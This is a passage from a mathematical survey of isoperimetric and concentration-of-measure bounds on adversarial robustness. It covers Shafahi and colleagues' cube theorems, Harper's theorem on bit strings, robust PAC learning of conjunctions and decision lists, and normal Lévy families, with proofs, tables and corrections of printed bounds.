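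Correlations between pixels have a much larger effect. Suppose the 3,072 coordinates form 1,536 pairs of neighbours, and each pair is uniformly distributed over the points of the unit square whose coordinates differ by at most 0.1. Each pair multiplies the density by about 5.3, so U_c is about 10¹¹⁰⁸. The guarantee then begins at r = 28.5, more than the typical distance between two random points of the cube. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are often more alike than this.

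A class with a large U_c can still be vulnerable, even though this argument cannot show it. In the example with coordinates between 0 and 0.99, shrinking the whole cube by 1% turns a uniformly random point into a random member of the class, and typically moves it by only 0.32. At least 99% of the cube is within distance 1 of a point with another label, so about 99% of the class is within 1.33 of such a point. Theorem 2 guarantees nothing for this class even at twice that distance, because it uses only the class's highest density, not its location in the cube.

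Shafahi and colleagues informally interpret U_c as an inverse measure of complexity. Images of a simple class vary in few ways and so occupy a small part of the cube, which makes U_c large. On their project page, they suggest that complex classes may have a much lower U_c and therefore be harder to defend.

As evidence, Shafahi and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 with MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels. The two datasets have almost the same dimension (3,072 and 3,136) and ten classes each, but the CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. This fits the interpretation, but they did not measure U_c for either dataset, and the two tasks differ in other ways. They also argue that enlarging an image raises U_c just enough to cancel the effect of the extra dimensions.

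### At least one image of a class

Theorem 4 asks for less: a single image of the class that an adversary can push to another label. It depends on the volume of the class's support, the set of images that the class can produce, and not on how densely the class fills it. If the label c covers less than half the cube, such an image exists in L2 whenever the support has volume at least

½·exp(−πr²).

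The proof expands the support itself. By the Gaussian bound, the r-expansion of a support of this volume fills at least half the cube. The label c covers less than half, so the expansion contains a point with another label, and that point is within r of some image in the support.

The required fraction of the cube's volume is 0.022 for r = 1, about 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ for r = 2 and 1.8 × 10⁻¹³⁷ for r = 10. For n = 3,072, a cube with sides of 0.903 has this last volume.

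Shafahi and colleagues present this result as tighter than Theorem 2, but the gain is limited to classes spread unevenly over their support. For an evenly spread class, both theorems begin to apply at the same budget if one uses Φ itself instead of the exponential bounds. As an example of an uneven class, suppose 1% of the class is spread evenly over 1% of the cube and the rest is packed so tightly that U_c is 10¹⁰⁰. Theorem 2 guarantees nothing until r is about 8.5, while Theorem 4 guarantees one vulnerable image at r = 1.12.

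Shafahi and colleagues also point out that, at r = √n, the theorem covers any class whose support contains a cube with sides of e^(−π), or about 0.043. They note that this guarantee does not imply a small perturbation. The condition is very weak, but so is the conclusion, because an adversary with a budget of √n can replace any image with any other.

### Changing only a few coordinates

Some attacks leave most of an image untouched and change a few pixels by any amount, sometimes only one. The natural measure here is L0. The route through Gaussian space fails for L0, because even a very short L2 move can change every coordinate. A different inequality, which Talagrand proves in *Concentration of Measure and Isoperimetric Inequalities in Product Spaces*, does apply:

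vol(A_r) ≥ 1 − exp(−r²/n)/vol(A).

The proof adds one coordinate at a time. Let f(x) be the smallest number of coordinates of x that one must change to reach A. Talagrand shows that, for every t > 0, the average of exp(t·f(x)) over the cube is at most

a(t)ⁿ/vol(A), with a(t) = ½ + (eᵗ + e⁻ᵗ)/4 ≤ exp(t²/4).

Suppose this holds in n − 1 dimensions, and cut the n-dimensional cube into slices, one for each value of the last coordinate. From a point x, one can either keep the last coordinate and move to the part of A in the same slice, or change the last coordinate, which adds 1 to the distance, and move to the part of A in any slice. The first option gives a good bound where A fills much of the slice, and the second limits the distance where A fills little or none of it. Talagrand averages the better of the two bounds over all slices and finds that the extra coordinate contributes at most one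 factor of a(t). Since exp(t·f) has a small average, f is rarely large, and Markov's inequality with t = 2r/n gives the result.

The argument needs only independent coordinates, so it holds in any product space. Lemma 4 of Shafahi and colleagues adapts it to L_p distances on the cube, with r^(2p) in place of r². Lemma 4 can be much looser than Lemma 3. For p = 2 and n = 3,072, expanding a set from half the cube to 99% of it takes a budget of 11.3 according to Lemma 4 and 0.93 according to Lemma 3, though Shafahi and colleagues describe Lemma 4 as slightly looser for large p.

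Theorem 3 is the corresponding statement about classes. If the label c covers at most half the cube, then with probability at least

1 − 2U_c·exp(−r²/n),

a random image of class c is misclassified already or receives a different label after a change to at most r of its coordinates. For n = 3,072 and U_c = 1, solving 2·exp(−r²/n) = 0.01 gives r = 127.6. An adversary who can change 128 coordinates, about 4% of the total, therefore succeeds on at least 99% of the class.

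With the same 128 coordinates, the guarantee drops to 90% for U_c = 10 and 52% for U_c = 50, and it disappears just above U_c = 103. The table gives the budgets that restore the guarantee to 99%. Its second column gives the width of the interval each coordinate would vary over at that U_c if all coordinates were independent and uniform. The L2 column uses Φ directly.

| U_c | Width of each coordinate's interval | L2 budget for 99% | Coordinates to change for 99% |
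|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.93 | 128 |
| 10³ | 0.998 | 1.70 | 194 |
| 10⁶ | 0.996 | 2.24 | 243 |
| 10¹² | 0.991 | 3.05 | 319 |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 0.928 | 8.6 | 851 |
| 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.473 | 27.1 | 2,663 |

In the last row, the theorem guarantees success on 99% of the class only if the adversary can change 87% of the image.

Even for U_c = 1, the theorem guarantees nothing until the adversary can change 47 coordinates, so it does not explain single-pixel attacks. This weakness is partly due to the constants. For example, from 99% of all points, about 64 changes are enough to reach the half of the cube where at most half of the coordinates exceed ½, compared with the general figure of 128. Talagrand also proves a sharper inequality, which lowers the general figure to 117 and approaches the right exponent, −2r²/n, for large r. Shafahi and colleagues use this version for the L0 case of Theorem 4. That case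 shows that if a class's support fills at least 0.27% of the cube, some image in the class is vulnerable to a change of 128 coordinates.

### Why the question is ill-posed

Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the question in their paper's title, "Are adversarial examples inevitable?", is ill-posed. Every classification problem has some limit on robustness that no classifier can exceed, so in one sense the answer is always yes. But the limit depends on the data distribution, the adversary's budget and the metric, which the question doesn't specify.

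For a class with U_c = 10¹², the theorems guarantee nothing at an L2 budget of 2, but at 3.1 they guarantee that more than 99% of the images are vulnerable. With an L0 budget of 3.1, an adversary could change only three coordinates, and the sparse theorem would guarantee nothing. A well-posed question must specify the distribution, the metric and the budget. It must also specify what share of images must be vulnerable, because Theorems 2 and 4 can give different answers for the same class.

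This question may still have no known answer for real images, because U_c is a property of the image distribution, and Shafahi and colleagues say that nobody can know such properties exactly. Very dense and low-dimensional classes escape the bounds here, as they do on the sphere, and they also mention classifiers that may decline to answer as another possible exception.

Even so, they suspect that the limits for complex images in high dimension are far worse than intuition suggests. The theorems support this only for classes that are spread widely over the cube. The correlated-pixel example shows that a class can be far from meeting this condition when neighbouring pixels resemble each other, and the density argument does not determine the limit for such a class.

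## Bit strings and Harper's theorem

If every pixel is either fully black or fully white, an image with n pixels is a string of n bits, which is a corner of the unit cube. In 1966, Lawrence Harper solved the isoperimetric problem on these corners for sets of every size. On the whole cube, nobody knows which error region of volume 1% expands least in high dimension.

The input distribution here is uniform, so each of the 2ⁿ strings has the same probability and μ(A) is the fraction of strings in A. Distance is Hamming distance, so a budget of r allows up to r bit flips. A Hamming ball is the set of all strings within a fixed distance of one string, its centre. The ball of radius k centred on the all-zeros string consists of the strings with at most k ones.

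Harper's theorem states that a Hamming ball has the smallest possible 1-expansion for a set with its number of strings. For sizes between those of two successive balls, the best set is a full ball plus part of the next layer, filled in a particular order. *An isoperimetric inequality for Hamming balls and local expansion in hypercubes*, a 2018 paper on a related problem, describes the theorem as a discrete analogue of the Gaussian inequality, with balls in place of half-spaces.

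### Counting on small cubes

There are eight bit strings of length three. Allowing one flip expands the pair 000 and 100 to six strings, and the opposite pair 000 and 111 to all eight. Among sets of four strings, the ball {000, 100, 010, 001} expands to seven, missing only 111, while a face of the cube, such as the four strings that end in 0, expands to all eight.

The opposite pair belongs to a family of sets called Hamming codes, which expand as fast as possible. In 1,023 dimensions, a Hamming code contains one in every 1,024 strings, and every other string is one flip away from a string in the code. A classifier whose errors formed such a code would have an error rate of about 0.1% and an adversarial risk of 100% at a budget of one bit. Harper's theorem describes the other extreme, where errors are arranged to be as hard to reach as possible.

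In four dimensions, a ball of radius 1 has five strings and a ball of radius 2 has eleven, so a set of eight must use half of the middle layer. The choice of strings within that layer matters:

| Eight strings in four dimensions | Size of the 1-expansion |
|---|---|
| All strings that start with 0 | 16 |
| Ball of radius 1, with 1100, 1010 and 0110 | 15 |
| Ball of radius 1, with 1100, 1010 and 1001 | 14 |

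The last row is the minimum. Its three extra strings all have a 1 in the first position, so they share more neighbours in the next layer.

### A proof by compression

To state the theorem for sets of every size, we list all the strings by how many 1s they contain, fewest first. If two strings have equally many 1s, the string with a 1 at the first position where they differ comes first. In three dimensions the list is 000, 100, 010, 001, 110, 101, 011, 111. By Harper's theorem, the first N strings in the list have the smallest 1-expansion of all sets of N strings.

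One way to prove this is by compression, which rearranges a set step by step without increasing its expansion. Reflections play the same role on the sphere. *Uniqueness in Harper's vertex-isoperimetric theorem* (2018) cites a 1991 paper by Bollobás and Leader on compression.

Assume that the theorem holds in n − 1 dimensions. Pick one bit position and cut a set A into two slices, L for the strings with a 0 there and U for those with a 1. After we delete that bit, both slices are sets of strings of length n − 1. An adversary who may flip one bit can either flip a bit within a slice or cross to the other slice, so the expansion of A has the slices

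L₁ ∪ U and U₁ ∪ L,

where L₁ and U₁ are the 1-expansions of L and U. The first of these unions has at least max(|L₁|, |U|) strings.

We now replace L with the first |L| strings in the list for n − 1 dimensions, and U with the first |U|. By assumption, neither L₁ nor U₁ grows. The expansion of a starting segment of the list is also a starting segment, and one of any two starting segments contains the other. Each new union is therefore equal to the larger of its two parts, so the new set's expansion is at most as large as the old one's.

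We repeat this for every bit position. Each change moves strings towards the start of the list, so the process must stop. Suppose the final set contains a string y but misses an earlier string x. If x and y had the same bit in some position, compression in that position would have put x in the set before y. So x and y differ in every bit. Each string has only one opposite, so there can be only one such pair. The final set is therefore a starting segment whose last string has been swapped for the next one on the list.

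In three dimensions, that exception is a face of the cube, {000, 100, 010, 110}. Compression leaves it unchanged, although replacing 110 by 001 would give the ball, which has a smaller expansion. A direct count shows that undoing the swap never enlarges the expansion in any dimension, which completes the proof for one flip. Because expanding a starting segment gives another starting segment, repeating the argument r times extends the theorem to r flips.

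Sets that come close to the minimum must also look like balls. *Stability for vertex isoperimetry in the cube* (Keevash and Long, 2018) and *Vertex-isoperimetric stability in the hypercube* (2018) prove versions of this. If a classifier's risk against one flip is close to the lowest possible, almost all of its errors must therefore lie around a single string, or in a slightly more general ball-like shape.

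### How many bits an adversary needs

Diochnos and colleagues turned Harper's theorem into a bound on adversarial risk. To handle error rates that fall between two balls, they write

B(k, λ) = 2⁻ⁿ · [C(n, 0) + … + C(n, k − 1) + λ·C(n, k)],

where C(n, i) is the number of strings with exactly i ones. This is the probability of a partial Hamming ball, which contains all strings with fewer than k ones and a fraction λ of those with exactly k. Their Theorem 4.7 states that if μ(E) = B(k, λ), then

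μ(E_r) ≥ B(k + r, λ).

Their proof uses a 1967 inequality by Nigmatullin, but the result also follows from Harper's theorem and a count of neighbours. Each string with k ones has n − k neighbours in the layer above, and each string in that layer has k + 1 neighbours below. A fraction λ of one layer is therefore adjacent to at least a fraction λ of the next. The bound can be slightly low because it does not account for the best way to fill a layer. For eight strings in four dimensions, it guarantees an expansion of 13, and the true minimum is 14.

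For large n, the central limit theorem replaces the sums by a simple formula. The number of ones in a random string has mean n/2 and standard deviation √n/2, so a ball of probability p contains the strings with up to about n/2 + Φ⁻¹(p)·√n/2 ones. Each flip in the budget extends the ball by one layer. To raise an error rate p to an adversarial risk q, the adversary therefore needs at most about

r = √n · (Φ⁻¹(q) − Φ⁻¹(p))/2

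flips. This is the Gaussian formula with σ = √n/2.

Diochnos and colleagues also proved a version for every n, using Hoeffding's inequality. It states that a random string has at most n/2 − t ones with probability no more than exp(−2t²/n). A ball of probability p must then extend to within √(n·ln(1/p)/2) of the middle layer, and the same estimate on the other side gives

r = √(n·ln(1/p)/2) + √(n·ln(1/(1 − q))/2)

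for p ≤ ½ ≤ q. The table gives their results for an error rate of 1%, with the limiting values worked out for n = 10,000.

| Quantity | Limit for large n | Proved for every n | Limit at n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips for 50% adversarial risk | 1.17√n | 1.52√n | 117 |
| Flips for 99% adversarial risk | 2.34√n | 3.04√n | 234 |
| Average distance to error | 1.17√n | 1.53√n | 117 |

Their direct calculations for n = 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 agree with the limiting column. The coefficients are rounded up, and Theorem 4.7 itself gives 117 and 233 flips at n = 10,000. An adversary who changes 1.2% of the bits can therefore turn at least half of all inputs of that length into errors. For comparison, two random strings of that length differ in about 5,000 bits.

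For the average distance, the paper has a sign error. Corollary 4.12, as printed, bounds the average distance for large n by

√n·Φ⁻¹(μ(E))/2 + μ(E)·√(πn/8).

At an error rate of 1% this equals −1.16√n, and a distance cannot be negative. The proof finds the correct position for the edge of the ball but loses a minus sign when it subtracts that position from n/2. The correct bound is

d(E) ≤ −√n·Φ⁻¹(μ(E))/2 + μ(E)·√(πn/8),

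which gives the 1.17√n in the table.

### One hypothesis, three robustness values

Real error regions need not resemble Hamming balls. Diochnos and colleagues examined what these regions look like in a textbook learning problem, and how many bits an adversary seems to have to change under each of the three definitions of an adversarial example.

In this problem the true label is a monotone conjunction: a string is positive if certain bits are all 1, and negative otherwise. The learner must work out which bits count, and its hypothesis h is also a monotone conjunction. Write |c| and |h| for the number of variables in the true rule and the hypothesis. If the two rules share s variables, the hypothesis misses u and it wrongly includes w, the error rate is

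(2^w + 2^u − 2) · 2^(−s−u−w).

Suppose that n = 100, the true rule labels a string positive when 20 particular bits are all 1, and the hypothesis requires all 100 bits to be 1. The hypothesis errs on about one string in a million. An adversary can change its prediction on a typical string only by turning every 0 into a 1, which takes about 50 flips. An attack under the corrupted-instance definition also takes about 50, because the true label of a typical string is negative and the adversary has to get the altered string labeled positive. To produce an actual error, the adversary only has to set the 20 relevant bits to 1, which takes about ten flips because about ten of them are already 1. The true label of the altered string is then positive, but the hypothesis still labels it negative.

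In general, Diochnos and colleagues proved that the average number of flips is

- exactly |h|/2 + 2^(−|h|) under prediction change;
- between |h|/4 and |h| + ½ under the corrupted-instance definition;
- between min(|h|, |c|)/16 and min(|h|, |c|) + 1 under the error-region definition, unless the hypothesis is perfect, in which case it is infinite.

They then measured the three averages for hypotheses that two standard algorithms learned in 100 dimensions. They tried 30 sizes of true rule, from one variable to 100, with 500 runs per size. Every run used a new random rule and training sample. They estimated robustness by attacking 10,000 further random strings.

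The first algorithm, FIND-S, starts with all 100 variables and drops any that is 0 in a positive example. It received 7,232 examples, enough to guarantee an error rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence. When the rule had up to eight variables, FIND-S always found it exactly. When the rule had 20 or more, the training sample almost never contained a positive example, so FIND-S nearly always returned its starting hypothesis.

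The other method, the swapping algorithm, comes from Leslie Valiant's work on evolution as a form of learning. It repeatedly adds, removes or exchanges a variable and keeps changes that improve accuracy on a sample. At the accuracy used here, its rule never has more than eight variables. It also identifies short rules exactly, and it approximates longer ones by a conjunction of eight variables.

The table shows the approximate averages for three sizes of rule, calculated from the lengths of the hypotheses.

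| Variables in the true rule | Algorithm | Variables in the hypothesis | Error region | Prediction change | Corrupted instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | either | 5 | infinite | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 20 | FIND-S | 100 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 | swapping | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 50 | FIND-S | 100 | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| 50 | swapping | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The measurements followed this pattern. For FIND-S, the prediction-change and corrupted-instance curves were nearly the same, and the error-region curve was far below them except when the rule used nearly all the variables. For the swapping algorithm, all three curves were close together when the rule was long, because the hypothesis was shorter than the rule and so determined all three values.

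The choice of definition can therefore reverse which of two hypotheses looks more robust. Under the prediction-change definition, the 100-variable hypothesis for a 20-variable rule looks twenty times as robust as the five-variable hypothesis that matches its rule exactly.

The errors of the 100-variable hypothesis could be much farther from typical strings without violating Harper's theorem. A Hamming ball with the same one-in-a-million probability in 100 dimensions lies about 24 flips from a typical string, compared with ten for the actual errors.

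### Learning a rule against a few flipped bits

The bounds so far take the error rate as given. A learner might escape them by reducing its errors to almost nothing. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) studies how many examples this requires, using Valiant's framework of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. In this framework, the learner sees m random examples and must, with high probability, return a hypothesis whose error rate is below a chosen level. Learning is efficient in the number of examples if m grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The paper replaces the error rate with the adversarial risk, using the error-region definition.

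Without any assumption about the input distribution, robust learning fails even against one flip. Suppose the first two bits are always equal, and the true label is either the first bit or the second. A learner cannot distinguish these two rules from any number of examples. Flipping one of the two bits produces a string on which the rules disagree, so any hypothesis is wrong about that string under one of them. Its adversarial risk is therefore at least one half under at least one of the rules, even though its error rate may be zero. Gourdeau and colleagues extended this result to every class of rules except trivial ones, which contain either a single rule or two rules that disagree on every string. The isoperimetric bounds do not apply to the example, because all the errors lie on strings that never occur as inputs.

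Under the uniform distribution every string can occur, and whether robust learning is possible depends on the number of flips. Gourdeau and colleagues found that, for monotone conjunctions, a learner with a polynomial number of examples can withstand any fixed multiple of log n flips, but not a number that grows faster than log n.

The impossibility proof uses two conjunctions of 2r variables each, with no variable in common. A random string satisfies each conjunction with probability 4⁻ʳ. In a sample of up to about 0.35·4ʳ strings, the probability that no string satisfies either conjunction is at least 1/2. In that case, all the labels are negative, and the learner cannot tell which conjunction is the true rule.

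At least half of all strings have r or more ones among the 2r variables of the second conjunction, and almost none of these strings satisfy the first. The adversary can make such a string satisfy the second conjunction but not the first by flipping at most r bits. Whatever label the hypothesis gives the new string is wrong under one of the two conjunctions, so the adversarial risk is about a quarter or more for at least one of them.

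The size of 4ʳ also explains the role of the logarithm. When r = log₂ n, 4ʳ is the polynomial n², but it grows faster than every power of n if r grows faster than every multiple of log n.

To show that learning succeeds below that line, Gourdeau and colleagues analysed the same elimination method as FIND-S. There are two cases for a budget of log₂ n flips under the uniform distribution:

- If the true rule has at most about 4·log₂ n variables, a random string satisfies it with probability at least n⁻⁴. A polynomial sample then contains enough positive examples to eliminate every wrong variable, and the learner finds the rule exactly.
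- If the rule is longer, a typical string violates about half of its variables, which is more than the adversary can repair. The hypothesis contains every variable of the true rule, so it can be wrong only about strings that the rule labels positive. The adversary cannot reach any of these from a typical string.

The result also covers distributions in which flipping one bit changes a string's probability by at most a constant factor.

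### Between log n and √n

These limits are much lower than those from Harper's theorem. At n = 10,000, log₂ n is about 13, while the isoperimetric bound guarantees a risk of 50% for a classifier with a 1% error rate only after 117 flips. In the next table, the middle column gives the largest sample size at which the two conjunctions above have at least an even chance of looking identical, and the last column gives the limiting form of the bound from Harper's theorem.

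| Flips | Examples | Minimum risk at 1% error, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 355 | 1.3% |
| 13 | 2.3 × 10⁷ | 1.9% |
| 20 | 3.8 × 10¹¹ | 2.7% |
| 50 | 4.4 × 10²⁹ | 9.2% |
| 117 | 10⁷⁰ | 50% |

Geometry barely limits robustness against an adversary who can flip 20 bits. A classifier that errs on 1% of strings could have an adversarial risk of only 2.7% if its errors formed a Hamming ball. But learning an unknown conjunction of 40 variables well enough to be safe against the same adversary would take hundreds of billions of examples.

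The stricter limit arises because the learner has too little data, as in the Gaussian learning problem of Schmidt and colleagues, whereas Harper's bound depends only on the error rate. Comparing their work with the √n bound, Gourdeau and colleagues say their argument shows that for any learning algorithm there is a single rule it cannot learn.

The gap comes from the shape of the error region. Suppose that n = 10,000, the true rule has 40 variables, and FIND-S has seen only negative examples, so it returns the conjunction of all 10,000 variables. Its errors are the strings in which the true rule's 40 variables are all 1, so its error rate is 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. An adversary can reach these errors from 56% of strings with 20 flips. If the errors formed a Hamming ball instead, reaching them from half of all strings would take about 350 flips. The hypothesis's weakness would not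 show up at all under the other two definitions, since changing its prediction takes about 5,000 flips.

Isoperimetry can also directly give a lower bound on the number of examples needed for learning. By Hoeffding's inequality and Harper's theorem, a classifier with adversarial risk below one half must have an error rate of at most exp(−2r²/n). If a family contains rules that differ on very few strings, reaching such a low error rate takes many examples. In 2020 Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody used this argument to show that a broad range of problems require at least 2^Ω(r²/n) examples. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022) point out in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* that this bound is nontrivial only when r is at least of order √n. For example, when n = 10,000 and r = 20, the exponent r²/n is only 0.04.

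Their own lower bound is exponential in r. Learning monotone conjunctions against r flips takes at least 2^(κr) examples, for any constant κ below 2 and large enough n. Ordinary learning of conjunctions needs a number of examples proportional to n, so robust learning needs more once r exceeds about half of log₂ n. The bound also holds for every family that contains the monotone conjunctions. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), a thesis that develops the same line of work, lists decision lists and linear classifiers among these families.

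### Limits on how fast errors can spread

The 2022 paper also extended the positive result to k-decision lists, which are sequences of "if … then … else" rules that each test at most k bits. For every fixed k, a polynomial number of examples is enough for robust learning against an adversary who can flip log n bits. But the polynomial can be very large. For k = 2 and uniform inputs, the expression that governs the exponent of n equals 32,768 before any constant factor, so the theorem shows that learning is possible in principle but doesn't provide a practical method.

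Its proof uses an isoperimetric inequality in the opposite direction to Harper's. Harper's theorem gives a lower bound on how much a set expands, whereas robust learning needs an upper bound on how much the set of errors expands. No useful upper bound holds for all sets, as the Hamming code shows. But the strings on which two decision lists disagree form a union of sets, each described by a simple formula. The formula is an "and" of conditions, and each condition is an "or" of at most k statements about single bits.

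Gourdeau and colleagues proved that if few enough strings satisfy such a formula, then few strings are within log n flips of satisfying it. If many of the conditions share no bits with one another, a typical string violates so many of them that the adversary cannot repair them all. Otherwise, every condition contains at least one bit from some small group. Fixing the values of the bits in that group leaves conditions with at most k − 1 statements each, and the argument continues by induction.

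It is an open question whether this holds more widely. Gourdeau and colleagues ask whether any algorithm that learns a family efficiently in the ordinary sense also learns it robustly against log n flips under the uniform distribution. Results for every family studied by 2022 suggested that the answer is yes. Some families can be learned robustly against far more flips. A parity rule, for example, labels a string by whether certain bits contain an odd number of ones. Two different parity rules disagree on exactly half of all strings, so a learner that returns a parity rule with a small error rate has found the correct rule, and no number of flips can make that rule wrong. Under the corrupted-instance definition, by contrast, even the correct parity rule has an adversarial risk of 100% at a budget of one flip, because flipping a relevant bit always changes the label.

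More informative data can also change the answer. A learner that can ask for the label of any string can identify a monotone conjunction exactly with n questions. It starts from the all-ones string, which is always positive, and sets one bit at a time to 0. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022), in *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?*, considered a more realistic learner that can ask only about strings near its training examples. For general conjunctions, which may also require some bits to be 0, the total number of examples and questions this learner needs still grows exponentially with r under the uniform distribution.

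Gourdeau and colleagues then let the learner ask a stronger kind of question. The learner proposes a hypothesis and is told whether it agrees with the true rule on every string within some distance of a training example. If it doesn't, the learner receives a string on which the two disagree. They compare this to adversarial training with an attacker that always finds an error if one exists. If the distance is smaller than the adversary's budget, robust learning for arbitrary distributions remains impossible for many families of rules, however large the sample. For a distance equal to the budget, they give algorithms that succeed, including one for conjunctions and one for linear classifiers on bit strings.

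## Any concentrated space: normal Lévy families

Harper's theorem and Lévy's inequality identify the sets that expand least, but for most spaces those sets are unknown. Mahloujifar and colleagues therefore bound the adversarial risk using only an upper bound on the concentration function α(r).

### Two expansions

α(r) applies only to sets that fill at least half the space, so the proof expands the error region E twice, first to half the space and then to nearly all of it.

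For the first expansion, choose a budget r₁ with μ(E) > α(r₁). Then E_r₁ has probability above one half. To see why, suppose it doesn't, and let S be the set of points outside E_r₁.

1. S has probability at least one half, so its own r₁-expansion has probability at least 1 − α(r₁), which is more than 1 − μ(E).
2. The probabilities of this expansion and of E add up to more than 1, so the two sets share a point x.
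3. Because x is in the expansion of S, some point y of S lies within r₁ of x.
4. But x is an error, so y is within r₁ of an error and belongs to E_r₁. This contradicts the choice of S.

The second expansion follows from the definition of α. Since E_r₁ fills more than half the space, expanding it by r₂ leaves out at most α(r₂). Every point reached this way is within r₁ + r₂ of an error, so

μ(E_{r₁+r₂}) ≥ 1 − α(r₂).

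The proof uses only the probability of E, so it works for any other set of inputs one would like to avoid. Mahloujifar and colleagues also adapt it to changed predictions.

### The bounds for a normal Lévy family

A normal Lévy family is a sequence of spaces, one for each dimension n, that satisfy

α(r) ≤ k₁·exp(−k₂·r²·n)

with the same constants k₁ and k₂ throughout. Solving for the two budgets shows that the adversarial risk is at least 1 − γ whenever

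r > √(ln(k₁/μ(E))/(k₂n)) + √(ln(k₁/γ)/(k₂n)).

The first root alone brings the risk to one half. Theorem 3.7 of Mahloujifar and colleagues gives a smaller expression, with the two logarithms added under a single root. Their proof needs the sum of two roots, and the sphere is a counterexample to the printed version. With the half-sphere bound, k₁ is 0.63 and k₂ is ½ (ignoring the difference between n and n − 1). By the printed formula, a perturbation of 4.07/√n is enough to raise a 1% error rate to 99% risk, but if the errors form a cap, it takes 4.65/√n. The sum of two roots gives 5.75/√n.

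The gap between 5.75 and 4.65 comes entirely from the exponential estimate of α. With the sphere's actual concentration function, which is close to 1 − Φ(r√n), each expansion takes 2.33/√n and the total is 4.65/√n, so expanding in two steps does not weaken the bound on the sphere.

For the average distance to error, one can integrate 1 − μ(E_r) over all budgets. Up to r₁ the integrand is at most 1 − μ(E), and beyond r₁ it is at most α(r − r₁), so

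d(E) ≤ (1 − μ(E))·r₁ + ∫₀^∞ α(r) dr.

For a 1% error rate on the sphere this is 3.63/√n, compared with the true maximum of about 2.33/√n.

The guaranteed budget depends on the error rate only through the square root of a logarithm. If the error rate shrinks like a fixed power of 1/n, the budget is still of order √(ln n/n) and tends to zero. A classifier can avoid this only if its error rate is exponentially small in n. At an error rate of exp(−κn), the first budget tends to the fixed distance √(κ/k₂).

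### Which spaces qualify

Besides the sphere, Gaussian space and the Boolean hypercube, Mahloujifar and colleagues list several spaces that were new in this context.

One of these is the solid unit ball. Gromov and Milman's midpoint argument for the sphere works here too, and is simpler because the sets already have volume. It shows that if two subsets of the ball are at least r apart, the product of their shares of the ball is at most

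(1 − r²/4)ⁿ ≤ exp(−nr²/4).

If an error region fills 1% of the ball, the points more than r away from it fill at most a fraction 100·exp(−nr²/4) of the ball. This bound falls to 1% at r = 6.07/√n.

Solid cubes also form a normal Lévy family, by the comparison with Gaussian space. So do the special orthogonal groups SO(n), where SO(n) consists of all rotations of n-dimensional space. Each rotation is a matrix with n² entries, and the Frobenius distance between two rotations is the L2 distance between their lists of entries.

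The last new example is the set of all orderings of n items, such as the possible orders of a deck of cards. The distance between two orderings is the number of positions at which they differ. The coordinates are not independent, because no item can appear twice. Mahloujifar and colleagues give no constants for this family.

They also remark that "natural" probability spaces seem more likely to be Lévy families than not. Their examples are all highly symmetric or have independent coordinates, which makes them weak evidence about photographs. They leave it to future work to find out whether the space of images is concentrated.

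### Why some bounds shrink and others grow

Some papers describe the adversary's budget as order 1/√n and others as order √n, mostly because they measure distance in different units. The definition of a normal Lévy family assumes a scale on which typical distances stay the same as n grows. Distances on the unit sphere already do, but two random bit strings differ in about n/2 positions, so Hamming distances are divided by n. This turns a budget of √n flips into 1/√n.

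The table uses each space's usual units. Its last column gives a budget that is enough to raise a 1% error rate to 99% risk for any error region. The budgets for the sphere, Gaussian space and bit strings are the smallest possible for large n.

| Space | Distance | Typical distance between two points | Budget for 99% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit sphere | L2 | 1.41 | 4.65/√n |
| Unit ball | L2 | 1.41 | 6.07/√n |
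| Gaussian, σ = 1 | L2 | 1.41√n | 4.65 |
| Unit cube | L2 | 0.41√n | 1.86 |
| Bit strings | Hamming | n/2 | 2.33√n |
| Independent continuous coordinates | Hamming | n | 3.03√n |
| Rotations, SO(n) | Frobenius | 1.41√n | about 12.1/√n |

In every row but the last, the ratio of the budget to the typical distance is of order 1/√n. For rotations it is of order 1/n, because n is the dimension of the space being rotated, while the rotations themselves form a space of n(n − 1)/2 dimensions.

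### Independent coordinates of any kind

Product spaces under Hamming distance are the most flexible family on the list. Their coordinates must be independent, but they can be numbers, words or whole images, and each can have its own distribution. The 3.03√n figure follows from a single inequality.

Let f(x) be the number of coordinates of x that an adversary must change to reach the error region E. The mean of f is the average distance to error, d(E). Changing one coordinate changes f by at most 1, so if the n coordinates are independent, McDiarmid's inequality implies that f is t or more below d(E) with probability at most exp(−2t²/n). The same bound applies to the probability that f is t or more above d(E).

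On the error region itself f is zero, which is d(E) below the mean. So μ(E) is at most exp(−2d(E)²/n), and therefore

d(E) ≤ √(n·ln(1/μ(E))/2).

The limit above the mean then shows that all but a share γ of inputs are within

√(n·ln(1/μ(E))/2) + √(n·ln(1/γ)/2)

changes of an error. For bit strings, Diochnos and colleagues proved the same formula from Harper's theorem. The inequality for product spaces extends it to coordinates of any kind without a worse constant.

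Suppose a factory has 10,000 sensors that each measure something different and vary independently. The correct rule is to raise an alarm when at least 5,001 sensors read above their own medians. The classifier uses a threshold of 5,000 instead, so it is wrong only when exactly 5,000 sensors are above their medians, which happens 0.8% of the time. The formula guarantees that an adversary who can falsify 307 readings, about 3% of the total, can cause an error on at least 99% of inputs. Here 129 are enough, because the errors lie in the middle of the distribution.

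Without independence, the guarantee can disappear. If all 10,000 sensors reported the same temperature, any two possible inputs with different temperatures would differ in every coordinate.

The same argument gives the table's figure for rotations. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) quotes a concentration inequality for SO(n) under which a function that changes no faster than its argument exceeds its mean by t with probability at most exp(−(n − 2)t²/8). Each of the two expansions then requires a distance of √(8·ln 100/(n − 2)).

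The coordinates of a product space can even be training examples, which turns the theorem into one about poisoning attacks.

### One assumption for each class

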